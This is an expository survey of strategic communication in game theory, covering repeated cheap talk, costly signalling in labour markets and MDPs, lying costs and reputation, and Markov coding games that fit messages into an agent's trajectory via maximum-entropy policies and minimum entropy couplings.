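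The test can rule out outcomes that the receiver would like. Another example has three equally likely states, and in two of them the players' payoffs are mirror images. A sender who swaps its reports of those two states earns exactly what the receiver would have earned from truthful reports. So in equilibrium the receiver can't earn more than the sender. The receiver's highest equilibrium payoff is 2/3, although some combination of honest reports and actions would give it 1.

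Renault and colleagues also prove that no equilibrium yields payoffs outside the set that the two conditions describe, for chains in which the probability of moving to a particular new state is the same from every other state. Such chains include any chain with two states, states drawn independently each day, and states that stay fixed until a random shock redraws them. Patient players therefore reach the same payoffs whether light and heavy jobs alternate quickly or come in long runs, and persistence affects only how patient they must be. The results hold even if the sender knows all future states from the start.

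With other chains, the receiver can catch more lies by checking the order of the reports. Suppose the state moves around a circle of five positions, one step left or right each day. Both players get 1 if the receiver names the correct position and nothing otherwise, except that the sender gets 1 plus a small bonus if the receiver mistakes position 0 for 1 or 1 for 0. Counting reports can't stop the sender from swapping those two names. But if the sender says "1" when the state is 0, the state may be 4 the next day, and no honest sequence of reports jumps from 1 to 4. The sender must then either lie again and get nothing that day, or tell the truth and trigger permanent babbling. If the bonus is below 1/2, a sufficiently patient sender does better to report honestly.

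### A state that stays fixed

Quotas work only if the state keeps changing. If the caretaker books the same room every day and the robot's job never changes, an honest robot with a heavy job and a dishonest one with a light job both say "heavy" every day. *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013) studies this case with the preferences of the original booking game and a finite number of rounds, and finds that the receiver can still learn the state exactly.

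Golosov and colleagues group states that are far apart, so that only large exaggerations are possible within a group. Suppose the robot, with its bias of three minutes, first says only that the job takes 7.5, 22.5, 30 or 60 minutes. The closest two lengths are 7.5 minutes apart, more than twice the bias, so in the second round the robot does best to name the true length. They show how to divide all possible lengths into such groups, each with an average of 30 minutes, so the first booking is 30 minutes whichever group the robot names. If the robot cares only about the first booking, it is willing to name the right group, and the caretaker's second booking is exact. This two-round scheme works for any bias below 1/16 of an hour, or 3.75 minutes.

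A robot that cares about the second booking would name the wrong group at the first step. With a 22.5-minute job, its ideal booking is 25.5 minutes, so it could name the group of 4.5, 25.5, 33 and 57 minutes, which also averages 30, and then claim 25.5. To prevent this, Golosov and colleagues let the expert recommend early actions that vary between groups, so that an expert who names the wrong group loses as much at first as it gains later. The receiver follows these recommendations, even though they aren't its best actions given its beliefs, because the expert will otherwise babble and never reveal the exact state. With two fully patient players, the construction works only for a small bias and for certain horizons and prior beliefs.

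The receiver never learns the state exactly if the sender may only divide the range into ever finer intervals, as in the one-shot game. Such a sender can only babble in the repeated game if babbling is the only one-shot equilibrium. A sender who can group distant states under one message can convey some information even at a bias of 0.256 hours, just above the limit for informative one-shot talk. The sender says in the first round whether the state is extreme and, if it is, says in the second round which extreme. Over the two rounds, this lowers the receiver's total expected loss from 0.167 to 0.144 and the sender's from 0.298 to 0.275.

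*Dynamic signaling games with quadratic criteria under Nash and Stackelberg equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2020) examines the same preferences in a game with a finite number of rounds, where the state can change between rounds. Both players must act optimally after every history. In the last round, neither player can be rewarded or punished later, so the receiver's actions must be at least 2b apart, as in the one-shot game. The equilibrium is therefore quantized, meaning that the receiver's actions form a discrete set however finely the state varies.

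When each round has a new, independent state, Sarıtaş and colleagues extend this result backwards to every round. They assume that the one-shot game has a limited number of intervals in equilibrium and finitely many equilibria for each number of intervals. The sender's expected cost in the last round can then take only finitely many values. Among earlier messages that lead to the same future cost, the sender picks the one whose action it prefers in the current round, so those actions must also be at least 2b apart. There are therefore finitely many actions for each future cost, and finitely many in total. This conclusion does not apply to the fixed state of Golosov and colleagues because, by the last round, the receiver has narrowed the state down to a few separate points and can tell them apart from a quantized message.

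The quota in the light-and-heavy example would also fail if the last day were known. The robot would babble on that day whatever had happened before, so the caretaker would have no reason to make an unwanted short booking the day before. The same reasoning would then apply to each earlier day, back to the first.

### A sender that never sees the response

The threat to babble works only if the sender can see the receiver's actions. An earlier draft of *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2010) illustrates this with two equally likely states. Each player gets 2 when the receiver takes the cooperative action for the state, but in one state the receiver can take a selfish action that gives it 3 and the sender nothing. A sender who sees the actions can deter this by threatening to babble, which would leave the receiver with 1.5 on average. If the sender can't see them,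 the receiver takes the selfish action whenever honest reports make it possible.

*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) asks what repetition can still achieve when the sender sees neither the receiver's actions nor its own payoffs, like a doctor who never learns whether a patient took the medicine. Since the receiver's actions can't affect later messages, the receiver simply does what is best for it today, but it can still count the messages. Near-truthful reporting remains possible in the light-and-heavy example because a caretaker who believes the reports wants to follow them anyway.

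Jain's quotas apply to messages, which need not be truthful reports of the state. This matters for a sender that would profit from committing to a partly misleading rule. Jain adapts Lipnowski and Ravid's two-state example, in which the sender could get at most 1 from one-shot cheap talk and 5/3 with commitment. In Jain's version, the sender is a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, only one of which is good. The think tank prefers reform 2 regardless of which one is good.

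If the lawmaker allows each recommendation half the time, the think tank can tell the truth and earn 3/2. If the lawmaker instead allows "reform 2" two-thirds of the time, the think tank can use the committed sender's rule, which sometimes recommends reform 2 when it isn't good, and earn 5/3. The quota stops the think tank from recommending reform 2 every time, and because the think tank doesn't care which reform is good, it gains nothing by changing which days it makes each recommendation. Jain proves that any sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state can attain its full commitment payoff in this way.

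Other senders regain only part of the power to commit. Jain compares the repeated game to a single round in which the sender may change its rule only if each message stays as frequent as before. Patient players can reach every equilibrium payoff of that restricted game, and every average of such payoffs. If the states are independent from day to day, the players can reach no other payoffs. If the state is persistent, the receiver can sometimes do better by checking pairs of messages. In one example, the state stays the same from one day to the next with probability 2/3. The sender reports truthfully every other day and repeats its message on the day between. The receiver stops listening if a repeat doesn't match. The receiver's average payoff is 7/3, whereas no quota on single messages could give it more than 2.

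Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They also study an expert who can't see how far the decision-maker follows the advice, and find that the relationship can help communication but never restores commitment. They show that the repeated game is equivalent to cheap talk in which the sender can also destroy a limited amount of its own payoff ("burn money"). According to Jain, a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state gains nothing from repetition in this model, so the think tank's payoff would return to 1.

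The two results differ because Kuvalekar and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium concept. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the receiver must do what is best for it after every history. Under Jain's scheme, once the lawmaker has acted on the permitted number of "reform 2" messages, it must treat any further ones as "reform 1". If a further message still makes reform 2 more likely to be the better choice, that response is a mistake, and nothing discourages the lawmaker from adopting reform 2 because the think tank will never find out. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which allows arbitrarily small average gains from deviating as long as the same strategies work for all sufficiently patient players. In long blocks, the lawmaker rarely has to make such a mistake, so the average loss is tiny.

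However, the scheme depends on those rare mistakes. A lawmaker who always did what was best that day would never enforce the quota, and the think tank could recommend reform 2 as often as it liked. Jain's result is therefore most convincing for a receiver that follows a fixed procedure, such as an office that caps approvals by category, and less convincing for one that reconsiders each decision.

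### A receiver that acts in an MDP

In the models so far, the receiver's action affects payoffs but not later states. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) studies a receiver who acts in an MDP with a finite number of steps. Both players see the current state, and the sender also makes a private observation that affects rewards and the next state. The sender commits in advance to a signalling scheme, a rule that turns what it knows into a recommended action. The scheme must be persuasive, meaning that the receiver always does at least as well by following the recommendation. If the receiver disobeys once, the sender stops making recommendations.

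Earlier work on this problem mostly assumed a receiver that cares only about its immediate reward. A Markovian scheme, whose recommendations depend only on the current state and private observation, is then optimal for the sender. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that when the receiver plans ahead, a scheme that remembers earlier steps can give the sender strictly more reward than any Markovian scheme. With memory, the sender can later make up for opportunities that the receiver gave up by following its advice.

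For example, suppose that on some mornings the robot wants the caretaker to do a chore that lowers the caretaker's payoff by 1. In the afternoon, the caretaker must choose between two doors that are equally likely to be right, and only the robot knows which one is. The right door is worth 4 to the caretaker, so a guess is worth 2 on average. The robot can get the chore done by promising advice that raises the caretaker's expected afternoon payoff to at least 3. On mornings without a chore, that payoff only has to be at least 2, so the robot has more room to slant the advice in its own favour. A Markovian scheme would have to give the same advice in the same afternoon situation, whatever had happened in the morning.

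The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a full record of the past would be impractical. Bernasconi and colleagues replace it with a single number, the future reward that the sender has promised the receiver. Each recommendation depends on the state, the private observation and this promise, and the scheme then sets a new promise for the next step. They prove that such schemes can do as well as those with complete memory, as long as the sender keeps its promises.

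Adding memory also makes the problem easier to solve. Finding a Markovian scheme that comes within a certain constant factor of the sender's best payoff is NP-hard, even if the receiver may gain slightly by disobeying. With promises, an algorithm can match the sender's best payoff while letting the receiver gain at most ε by disobeying, in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε.

This receiver moves through an MDP, but the sender only gives advice. The next state and both players' rewards depend on the receiver's action and the sender's private observation, but not on the recommendation. In all these models of repeated talk, the sender's messages never change its own task.

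## Signals that cost the sender reward

Any robot can announce over a loudspeaker that it is capable, so the announcement conveys nothing if every robot wants the caretaker's approval. An action that lowers the robot's task reward can be more convincing, provided it would lower an incapable robot's reward more. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out this mechanism for job seekers.

### Education as a signal

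In Spence's main example, an employer can't tell before hiring whether an applicant will produce 1 or 2. Applicants choose an amount of education y, which costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The education makes nobody more productive. Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least y* of education are the productive ones, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Nobody then has a reason to choose any amount except 0 or y*. The less productive applicants choose 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

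1 < y* < 2

and the employer's experience with the people it hires then confirms its belief. Each y* in this range gives a separating equilibrium. A higher y* doesn't improve the sorting and only makes the productive applicants spend more. In the limit y* = 1, the less productive applicants are just willing to stay at 0. Economists call this the least-cost separating outcome, or the Riley outcome after John Riley.

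The example works because it satisfies the single-crossing condition: moving from a lower signal to a higher one costs the higher type less. For any y′ > y,

c_high(y′) − c_high(y) < c_low(y′) − c_low(y)

An applicant's indifference curve joins the combinations of wage and education that the applicant finds equally good. On a graph of wage against education, its slope is 1 for a low type and 1/2 for a high type, so a low type's curve crosses a high type's curve only once. If a wage rise just compensates a low type for more education, a high type strictly prefers to accept the extra education and the higher wage.

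Single crossing does not guarantee separation. Spence imagines that education comes only in amounts of one or three units. Three units would cost a productive applicant 1.5, which is more than the wage gain of 1, and one unit is too little to deter less productive applicants.

There are also pooling equilibria. Let q be the share of less productive applicants. If the employer infers nothing from education below a high enough threshold, everyone stays at 0 and earns the average product, 2 − q. Education can also become an entrance requirement that conveys no information. Everyone then acquires the same positive level y*, because the employer would assume that an applicant with less is one of the less productive. This equilibrium requires y* to be below 1 − q.

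Separation can leave every applicant worse off. With q = 1/2, everyone earns 1.5 if nobody signals. In a separating equilibrium, the less productive applicants earn 1 and the more productive ones keep 2 − y*/2, which is below 1.5 because y* is above 1. No applicant gains by skipping the education alone, because the wage without it is 1. When productive applicants are a minority, some separating equilibria benefit them. If education costs the two types a₁y and a₂y, where a₂ < a₁, such an equilibrium exists when q > a₂/a₁.

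Spence also shows that two visibly different groups with identical abilities and signalling costs can settle on different education thresholds, such as 1.1 and 1.9. Productive members of the second group then need far more education to show that they are productive.

### What the intuitive criterion rules out

Many of these equilibria depend on what the employer would believe after seeing an amount of education that nobody chooses, which Bayes' rule leaves open. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed restrictions on such beliefs in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Noldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, write one of them, the intuitive criterion, as a formula for Spence's example. Let π₁ and π₂ be the equilibrium payoffs of the low and high types. After an unexpected amount t, the employer must be certain that the applicant is the high type if

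π₁ > 2 − t and π₂ < 2 − t/2

The first inequality means that a low type would lose by choosing t even if it then earned the top wage. The second means that a high type would gain.

Suppose a quarter of applicants are low types and everyone chooses t = 0, earning 1.75. A low type would lose by choosing any t above 0.25, while a high type could gain from any t below 0.5. Only a high type could therefore gain from t = 0.4, so the employer must pay 2 to an applicant who chooses it. High types then deviate, and pooling is no longer an equilibrium. The same reasoning eliminates every equilibrium except the least-cost separating one, in which low types end up with 1 and high types with 1.5, both less than the 1.75 they got from pooling.

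That outcome is the same however rare the low types are. If they made up 1% of applicants, the criterion would still reject a pooling equilibrium in which everyone earns 1.99. One objection is that the criterion compares the deviation with a pooling wage that would fall if high types deviated. If all high types chose 0.4, the wage for choosing 0 would drop to 1, and low types would then gain from choosing 0.4 too. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list approaches that avoid such objections, for instance by assuming that receivers observe signals with noise. Any observation can then occur in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule always determines the receiver's belief.

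### The price of a signal in an MDP

For an agent in an MDP, the counterpart of education is an action that it would not take if it cared only about the task. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total reward that the agent can earn from state s onwards. Q*(s, a) is the highest it can earn if it first takes action a:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)

V*(s) = max Q*(s, a) over all actions a

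The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The reward lost by taking a in s is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. In the hall of the first example, the robot can reach the door in four steps by going left or six by going right, so V* at the start is −4, Q* for turning right is −6 and the loss is 2. The robot incurs the whole loss with its first turn, because no action after that is better than walking on. Turning back after one step would also take six steps in total.

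The total price of a signalling policy π is the expected sum of these gaps. To see why, take a task that ends after H steps, with the number of remaining steps included in the state and V* equal to zero at the end. Given s and a, the expected value of r + V*(s′) is Q*(s, a), where r is the reward at that step. The expected gap at step t is therefore

E[V*(s_t) − r_t − V*(s_{t+1})]

When these terms are added over all steps, every V* except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is V*(s₀) minus the expected total reward. Writing J(π) for the policy's expected return,

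V*(s₀) − J(π) = E_π[ Σ (V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)) ]

A designer can thus solve the task once, ignoring the observer, and then calculate how much reward any signalling policy loses. A robot that turns right on a quarter of days loses 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 on average, which matches the earlier return of −4.5. The expectation is over the states that the signalling policy visits, so a small gap in a state the agent visits constantly can reduce the return more than a large gap in a rare one. If later rewards are discounted, the gap at step t is discounted by the same factor as the reward at that step.

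### A detour that only a capable robot can afford

Agents with different abilities have different transitions or rewards, so the same action has a different gap for each. Suppose two kinds of robot can both reach the door along a level route using 4 units of battery charge. Going over a ramp instead takes a capable robot 5 units and an incapable one 7, so the detour uses 1 extra unit for the capable robot and 3 for the incapable one. The caretaker sees the route but not the battery, and may approve the robot for a harder job. Approval is worth 2 units of charge to either robot. Three robots in ten are capable, and the caretaker approves a robot only if the probability that it is capable is at least one half.

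If the caretaker approves exactly those robots that take the ramp, a capable robot gains 2 − 1 = 1 by taking it, while an incapable one would end up with 2 − 3 = −1. The caretaker's rule is then correct every time. More generally, if approval is worth B, this separation needs

1 ≤ B ≤ 3

If B is below 1, approval isn't worth the detour for any robot. If B is above 3, incapable robots would take the ramp too if it always led to approval. But if they all did, only 30% of the robots on the ramp would be capable, and the caretaker would approve none of them. In one equilibrium, three in seven incapable robots take the ramp, so half the robots on it are capable, and the caretaker approves a fraction 3/B of them. An incapable robot then gains nothing on average from the detour, so it is willing to randomise.

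| Value of approval | Robots that take the ramp | Approved after the ramp | Capable robot's net gain | Information about the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | none | 0 | 0 bits |
| 2 | all capable ones | all | 1 | 0.88 bits |
| 4 | all capable ones, 3/7 of the others | 3/4 | 2 | 0.28 bits |

If the value of approval rises further, the caretaker approves proportionally fewer robots, so the capable robot's net gain stays at 2.

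At B = 2 there is also a pooling equilibrium in which every robot takes the level route and the caretaker would regard a robot on the ramp as probably incapable. The intuitive criterion rules this out, because an incapable robot would lose by taking the ramp even if it won approval. At B = 4 the criterion no longer rules out pooling, because either type of robot could gain by taking the ramp if it won approval. Noldeke and van Damme use a stricter test, which attributes an unexpected signal to the type that would gain from sending it under the widest range of responses. A capable robot would take the ramp if its chance of approval were above 1/4, and an incapable one only if it were above 3/4. Under this test the caretaker must therefore believe that a robot on the ramp is capable, which rules out the pooling equilibrium.

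If seven robots in ten are capable, the caretaker approves by default. At B = 2, there is then a pooling equilibrium in which all robots take the level route and receive 2. There is still a separating equilibrium, in which capable robots net 1 and incapable ones get nothing. The caretaker prefers the separating equilibrium, but both kinds of robot are worse off in it. The intuitive criterion rules out neither, because no robot in the pool can gain from taking the ramp, and no route is unexpected in the separating equilibrium. In Spence's model, by contrast, wages rise with every increase in the employer's confidence, so a high type in a pool always has something left to gain.

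The breakdown above B = 3 happens because the ramp is too short. If robots could choose a detour of any length ℓ, with capable robots losing ℓ in reward and incapable ones losing 3ℓ, a length of B/3 would always be enough to separate them. At B = 2, that is two-thirds of the ramp. But a given MDP offers only certain actions. Noldeke and van Damme study a similar cap in Spence's example, where education cannot exceed a limit L below 1. Full separation is then impossible, and their stricter test leaves a single outcome. If L is larger than the share of high types, all high types acquire the maximum education and low types randomise between the maximum and none. If L is smaller, everyone acquires the maximum and the employer learns nothing.

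### Costs that are the same for every type

If both robots lost 1.5 reward by climbing the ramp, approval worth 2 would attract both, and no value of approval would attract only the capable one. Spence similarly argues that if education cost everyone the same, it could never convey useful information in equilibrium, although everyone might still have to buy it. A fee that is the same for every message doesn't affect which message the sender chooses. If each announcement used one unit of battery charge, that would affect only the choice between speaking and staying silent.

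A signal that reduces every type's reward equally can still separate the types if they value the receiver's response differently. Suppose taking the ramp reduces either robot's reward by 1.5, but approval is worth 2 to a capable robot and only 1 to an incapable one, which would struggle with the harder job. Only the capable robot then takes the ramp, because only its benefit from approval exceeds the reward it gives up.

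Austen-Smith and Banks (2000), in *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, apply this idea to Crawford and Sobel's game by letting the sender destroy some of its own payoff as well as talk. In the booking game, where the robot wants each booking to be b longer than the job, a robot with a longer job gains more from a longer booking. It can therefore prove the job's length θ by burning 2bθ. If it instead burned the amount for a length r, its total loss would be

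(r − θ − b)² + 2br

which is smallest at r = θ. The caretaker learns every length exactly, but the robot pays heavily. With the three-minute bias, its average loss is 0.0525, against 0.018 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

Kartik's *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2006) corrects part of this analysis. Austen-Smith and Banks had argued that one can take any cheap-talk equilibrium, keep its number of costless messages and add a range of high types that reveal themselves by burning money. Their proof leaves out a term, though the claim holds in the uniform-quadratic game. For the general case, Kartik proves a version with one fewer costless message, which is enough to show that full revelation is always an equilibrium. He also proves that, outside knife-edge cases, burned money cannot make costless messages influential where they weren't already. As the amount the sender can burn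 shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach those of cheap talk.

### When lying has a price

A cost of lying differs between types of sender. Claiming that a job takes 40 minutes is a smaller lie for a robot with a 30-minute job than for one with a 10-minute job. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's game. The cost may represent the risk of an audit, the effort of falsifying figures or a dislike of lying. If there is a probability q that the receiver is credulous and believes every message literally, the effect is similar, with a strength of q/(1 − q).

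In his worked example, a sender with type θ who claims ρ pays k(ρ − θ)², where k measures how costly lying is. If the receiver can work out the type from the claim, appearing slightly longer brings the robot a benefit at rate 2b, while the additional exaggeration costs 2k(ρ − θ)ρ′. In equilibrium the two are equal:

ρ′(θ) = b / (k(ρ(θ) − θ))

Every robot with a job of more than zero minutes therefore exaggerates. The caretaker expects this and corrects for it, so a robot that told the truth would get too short a booking. With b = 1/20 and k = 1/4, a robot with a 20-minute job claims about 31 minutes and the caretaker books 20. The exaggeration approaches b/k, or 12 minutes, as jobs get longer. The largest possible claim is 60 minutes, so all robots with jobs longer than about 48 minutes claim 60, and the caretaker books 54 for each.

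Kartik proves that some pooling at the top is unavoidable for any k, at least in equilibria where a longer job never leads to a smaller claim. As k grows, the pool shrinks and claims approach the truth. If k is very small, almost everyone makes the highest claim, and robots can distinguish themselves only by adding costless remarks to it, as in cheap talk. Cheap talk is informative only when b is below 1/4, but lying costs raise this limit to k + 1/4, so the receiver can learn something under a larger conflict of interest.

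For the three-minute bias, the average losses under different arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Caretaker's loss | Robot's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Cheap talk, three messages | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Burned money, full revelation | 0 | 0.0525 |
| Lying cost with k = 1/4 | 0.0007 | 0.010 |
| Robot commits to honesty | 0 | 0.0025 |

The lying cost benefits even the robot that bears it, because the bookings fit much better. The caretaker also does better with the lying cost than by letting the robot make its own bookings, which would cause a loss of 0.0025. Kartik's numerical results indicate that the receiver prefers listening over delegating at every bias when k is at least 1/4.

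### A reputation for honesty

In Kartik's model the receiver knows how costly lying is for the sender. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) makes this cost, c, the sender's private type. A patient sender advises a new receiver each day, and each receiver sees all past states and recommendations. The state is high with probability p, below 1/2, and the receiver wants to take the high action only if the high state is at least as likely as the low one. The sender always gains 1 from the high action and loses c by lying. Every possible c is below 1, so any sender would lie to a receiver who believed the lie.

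Honesty is now the costly signal, because a sender who tells the truth when the state is low and the receiver would believe a lie gives up 1 − c. With two types of sender, the one with c = 0.8 gives up 0.2 and the one with c = 0.2 gives up 0.8, so honesty can build a reputation for having the higher c.

If receivers knew c, the sender could earn at most p on average, which is what constant honesty yields. With private costs, Pei finds that the highest payoff for a very patient sender of type c approaches

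p × [1 + (c_max − c) / (2p + c_max(1 − 2p))]

where c_max is the highest cost that receivers consider possible. With p = 0.3, the type with c = 0.8 still earns 0.3, but the type with c = 0.2 can earn about 0.50. If it could commit to a rule, it would earn 0.54. As c_max approaches 1, every type's payoff approaches its commitment payoff.

The low-cost sender has to benefit from lies for a very long time without exposing itself. In Pei's construction, the high-cost type also lies occasionally, so a single lie is only weak evidence that the sender is the low-cost type. The low-cost type always lies when receivers are almost convinced that it is the high-cost type, then rebuilds its reputation by reporting honestly. A sender that lies too often enters a permanent phase with a low payoff. In the sender's best equilibria, no type randomises between honesty and lying in every situation, so none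 follows the committed rule day by day.

Adding a type whose lying cost is above 1 can make the others worse off. Pei calls such types ethical because their lying cost exceeds what they gain from a lie. If one ethical type has a very high lying cost, ethical types with lower costs can do better by imitating it. This limits how often they are willing to lie, so a lie becomes stronger evidence that the sender is unethical.

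### Separation at once or over time

Choosing the ramp was a single decision, but the caretaker could react before the robot reached the top. Suppose the extra loss of reward builds up evenly and a robot can leave the ramp at any point. If only capable robots ever started up the ramp, the caretaker would be certain after the first third that the robot was capable, and would have no reason to delay approval. An incapable robot would then give up 1 unit of reward for approval worth 2, so it would start up the ramp too.

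Anat Admati and Motty Perry raised this problem for education in 1987 and concluded that separation is impossible if firms can hire students before they finish. Noldeke and van Damme divide time into short periods and let two firms make wage offers in each. No equilibrium that passes their stricter test separates the types completely, but separation becomes complete as the periods shrink to zero. In that limit, the outcome is the same least-cost one as when applicants commit to an education in advance.

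Competition between the firms makes this possible. In the continuous-time version, both firms know almost at once that a student is a high type, yet neither offers the wage of 2 until the student has spent the full time in education. A firm that offered less than 2 earlier would gain nothing, because its rival would immediately offer 2 and the student would wait for that. The robot on the ramp has only one caretaker, so this explanation doesn't apply there.

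*Only Time Will Tell* (2020) finds that a sender who cannot commit to future actions can still signal through attrition. At each stage, the weakest type randomises between revealing itself and imitating the stronger ones. If a third of the remaining incapable robots left the ramp on each stretch, the probability that a robot still on it was capable would rise from 30% to 39%, then 49%, then 59%. The paper also describes work by Charles Roddie in which types separate immediately but senders must keep signalling, because a sender's type may change over time.

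In *Repeated signaling games*, Kaya (2009) shows that when the sender's type is fixed and the receiver sees every action, many complicated sequences of signals can separate a strong type from a weak one. She finds the sequences that do this with the least lost reward by adding a measure of reputation as a state variable, which turns the search into a step-by-step problem much like an MDP.

If the receiver observes the sender's effort only through noise, it cannot learn the sender's type at once, even when the types behave differently. In *Dynamic Noisy Signaling*, Heinsalu (2018) finds that the sender then weighs spreading its effort evenly against influencing beliefs when they bring a return. If the return rises and then falls, the optimal level of effort rises slowly, peaks before the return does and falls quickly. Advertising data show the same pattern. In *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options*,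 Cetemen and Margaria (2024) model a receiver who also decides when to stop watching and take an irreversible action. They give conditions under which both types of sender always choose a higher action than their immediate payoff would justify, so the weaker type also gives up some immediate payoff to signal.

Noise can even reverse the usual pattern. *Good signals gone bad* (Heinsalu, 2017) describes equilibria in which the type with the higher cost of effort works harder at first. The low-cost type can make up for a weak start later, but catching up would take too much effort for the high-cost type. The same observation can therefore help the sender in one period and hurt it in another, depending on which type the receivers expect to be working harder.

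## Sending a message through an agent's trajectory: Markov coding games

A costly signal of ability works because a less capable sender would lose more by sending it. A sender that wants the same thing as the receiver doesn't need to prove its ability, but it still has to fit a message into the actions of a task while losing as little reward as possible. In 2022, Sokota and colleagues defined this problem as the Markov coding game and proposed an algorithm for it.

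### The game

A Markov coding game consists of an MDP, a set of messages, a prior probability for each message and the message priority ζ. It has four steps:

1. Chance picks a message according to the prior, and only the sender sees it.
2. The sender plays the MDP to the end. Each action may depend on the message as well as on the state.
3. The receiver sees the sender's complete trajectory.
4. The receiver guesses the message.

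Both players then get the return from the MDP, plus ζ if the guess is correct. The message affects neither rewards nor transitions. If some wrong guesses are better than others, as with a picture that has only a few wrong pixels, the players can instead minimise the distance between the message and the guess.

Sokota and colleagues' smallest example has one state and ends after one action. Its three actions give rewards of 4, 3 and 0, and there are two equally likely messages.

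| Sender's rule | Average return | Correct guesses | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action worth 4 for both messages (babbling) | 4 | 1/2 | 4 + ζ/2 |
| Action worth 4 for one message, 3 for the other | 3.5 | all | 3.5 + ζ |
| Action worth 4 for one message, 0 for the other | 2 | all | 2 + ζ |

Signalling with the actions worth 4 and 3 is better than babbling when ζ is above 1. Replacing the action worth 3 with the worthless one would convey the same information but earn 1.5 less reward, so the worthless action is never the best signal here.

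With three equally likely messages, the sender would have to use the worthless action to give each message its own action. Giving a second message its own action lowers the average return by 1/3 and raises the probability of a correct guess by 1/3, so it is worthwhile when ζ is above 1. Giving the third message its own action lowers the average return by 4/3 for the same gain in accuracy, so it is worthwhile only when ζ is above 4. When ζ is between 1 and 4, the best code uses the same action for two of the messages.

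In a coding game, the value of an action depends on its reward, the states that follow, and what the sender would have done with a different message. For example, if the sender would also have taken the action worth 3 for the first message, that action doesn't convey the second. This makes it hard to improve a code one action at a time, and independent learners can end up babbling.

### Free signals and data compression

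If every reward is zero, signalling sacrifices no reward, and the game is called a referential game. In Sokota and colleagues' version, the state only counts T steps, regardless of the sender's actions. With k actions available at each step, the sender can convey up to kᵀ distinct messages. One step with two actions and two messages gives Lewis's signalling game.

Data compression is another special case. The MDP has one state, each symbol is an action with a reward of −1, and a further action ends the game with a reward of 0. The return is minus the number of symbols sent. Suppose four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the symbols are 0 and 1. The best code that distinguishes all four messages ends the game immediately for the most likely one and sends 0, 1 and 00 for the others, which takes 0.625 symbols on average. This code is worth using only when ζ is above 2, because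 the last message takes two symbols to convey. Giving symbols different rewards models a channel that penalizes some symbols more than others, and limiting the number of steps caps the length of the code.

Engineers have also studied channels whose reliability changes according to a Markov process. In a Markov coding game, every signal arrives intact, and the Markov process determines how much task reward the sender gives up to send it.

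### A policy with room for a message

The algorithm, called MEME, begins by solving the MDP without any message. An ordinary solution would be of little use, because its actions are predictable. MEME therefore uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ [ R(s_t, a_t) + α H(A_t | s_t) ]

The second term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s_t. The weight α, called the temperature, determines how much reward the agent will give up to be less predictable.

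Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, set out the solution. For a task with finitely many actions and no discounting, it is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

where the sum in the first line runs over next states and the sum in the second over actions. These formulas measure entropy with natural logarithms, so that one unit is about 1.44 bits. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the second line, a log-sum-exp, replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary equation and turns back into it as the temperature falls to zero. At any higher temperature, every action keeps some probability, and better actions have more. With rewards of 4, 3 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%.

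The values V include the agent's expected future entropy, so the policy also favours states that leave many options open. Suppose a robot can reach a door by three equally long routes, two through one corridor and one through another. A robot that randomised step by step between equally good actions would pick each corridor half the time, so its routes would have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The maximum-entropy policy picks the corridor with two paths two times in three, which makes all three routes equally likely and gives an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three routes. Haarnoja and colleagues stress that the objective maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory, unlike choosing greedily at each step.

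### Coupling messages with actions

Both players receive the policy π before the game. The sender then has to make its actions depend on the message without changing how often it takes each action overall.

At each step, let b(m) be the probability of message m given the trajectory so far. The sender constructs a table ν(m, a) of joint probabilities in which the entries for each message add up to b(m) and the entries for each action add up to π(a | s). Such a table is a coupling of the two distributions. Multiplying b(m) by π(a | s) gives one coupling, but then the action is independent of the message and conveys nothing. The information that an action conveys is

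I(M; A) = H(M) + H(A) − H(M, A)

The belief fixes the first term on the right and the policy fixes the second, so the sender conveys the most information by minimizing the joint entropy H(M, A). This is the minimum entropy coupling problem.

Take two equally likely messages, X and Y, and a policy that takes an action worth 4 with probability 0.7 and an action worth 3 with probability 0.3. A minimum entropy coupling is

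| | Action worth 4 | Action worth 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Message Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

To send X, the sender always takes the action worth 4. To send Y, it takes the action worth 3 with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and the action worth 4 otherwise. The joint entropy is 1.485 bits, so the action conveys 1 + 0.881 − 1.485, or about 0.40 bits.

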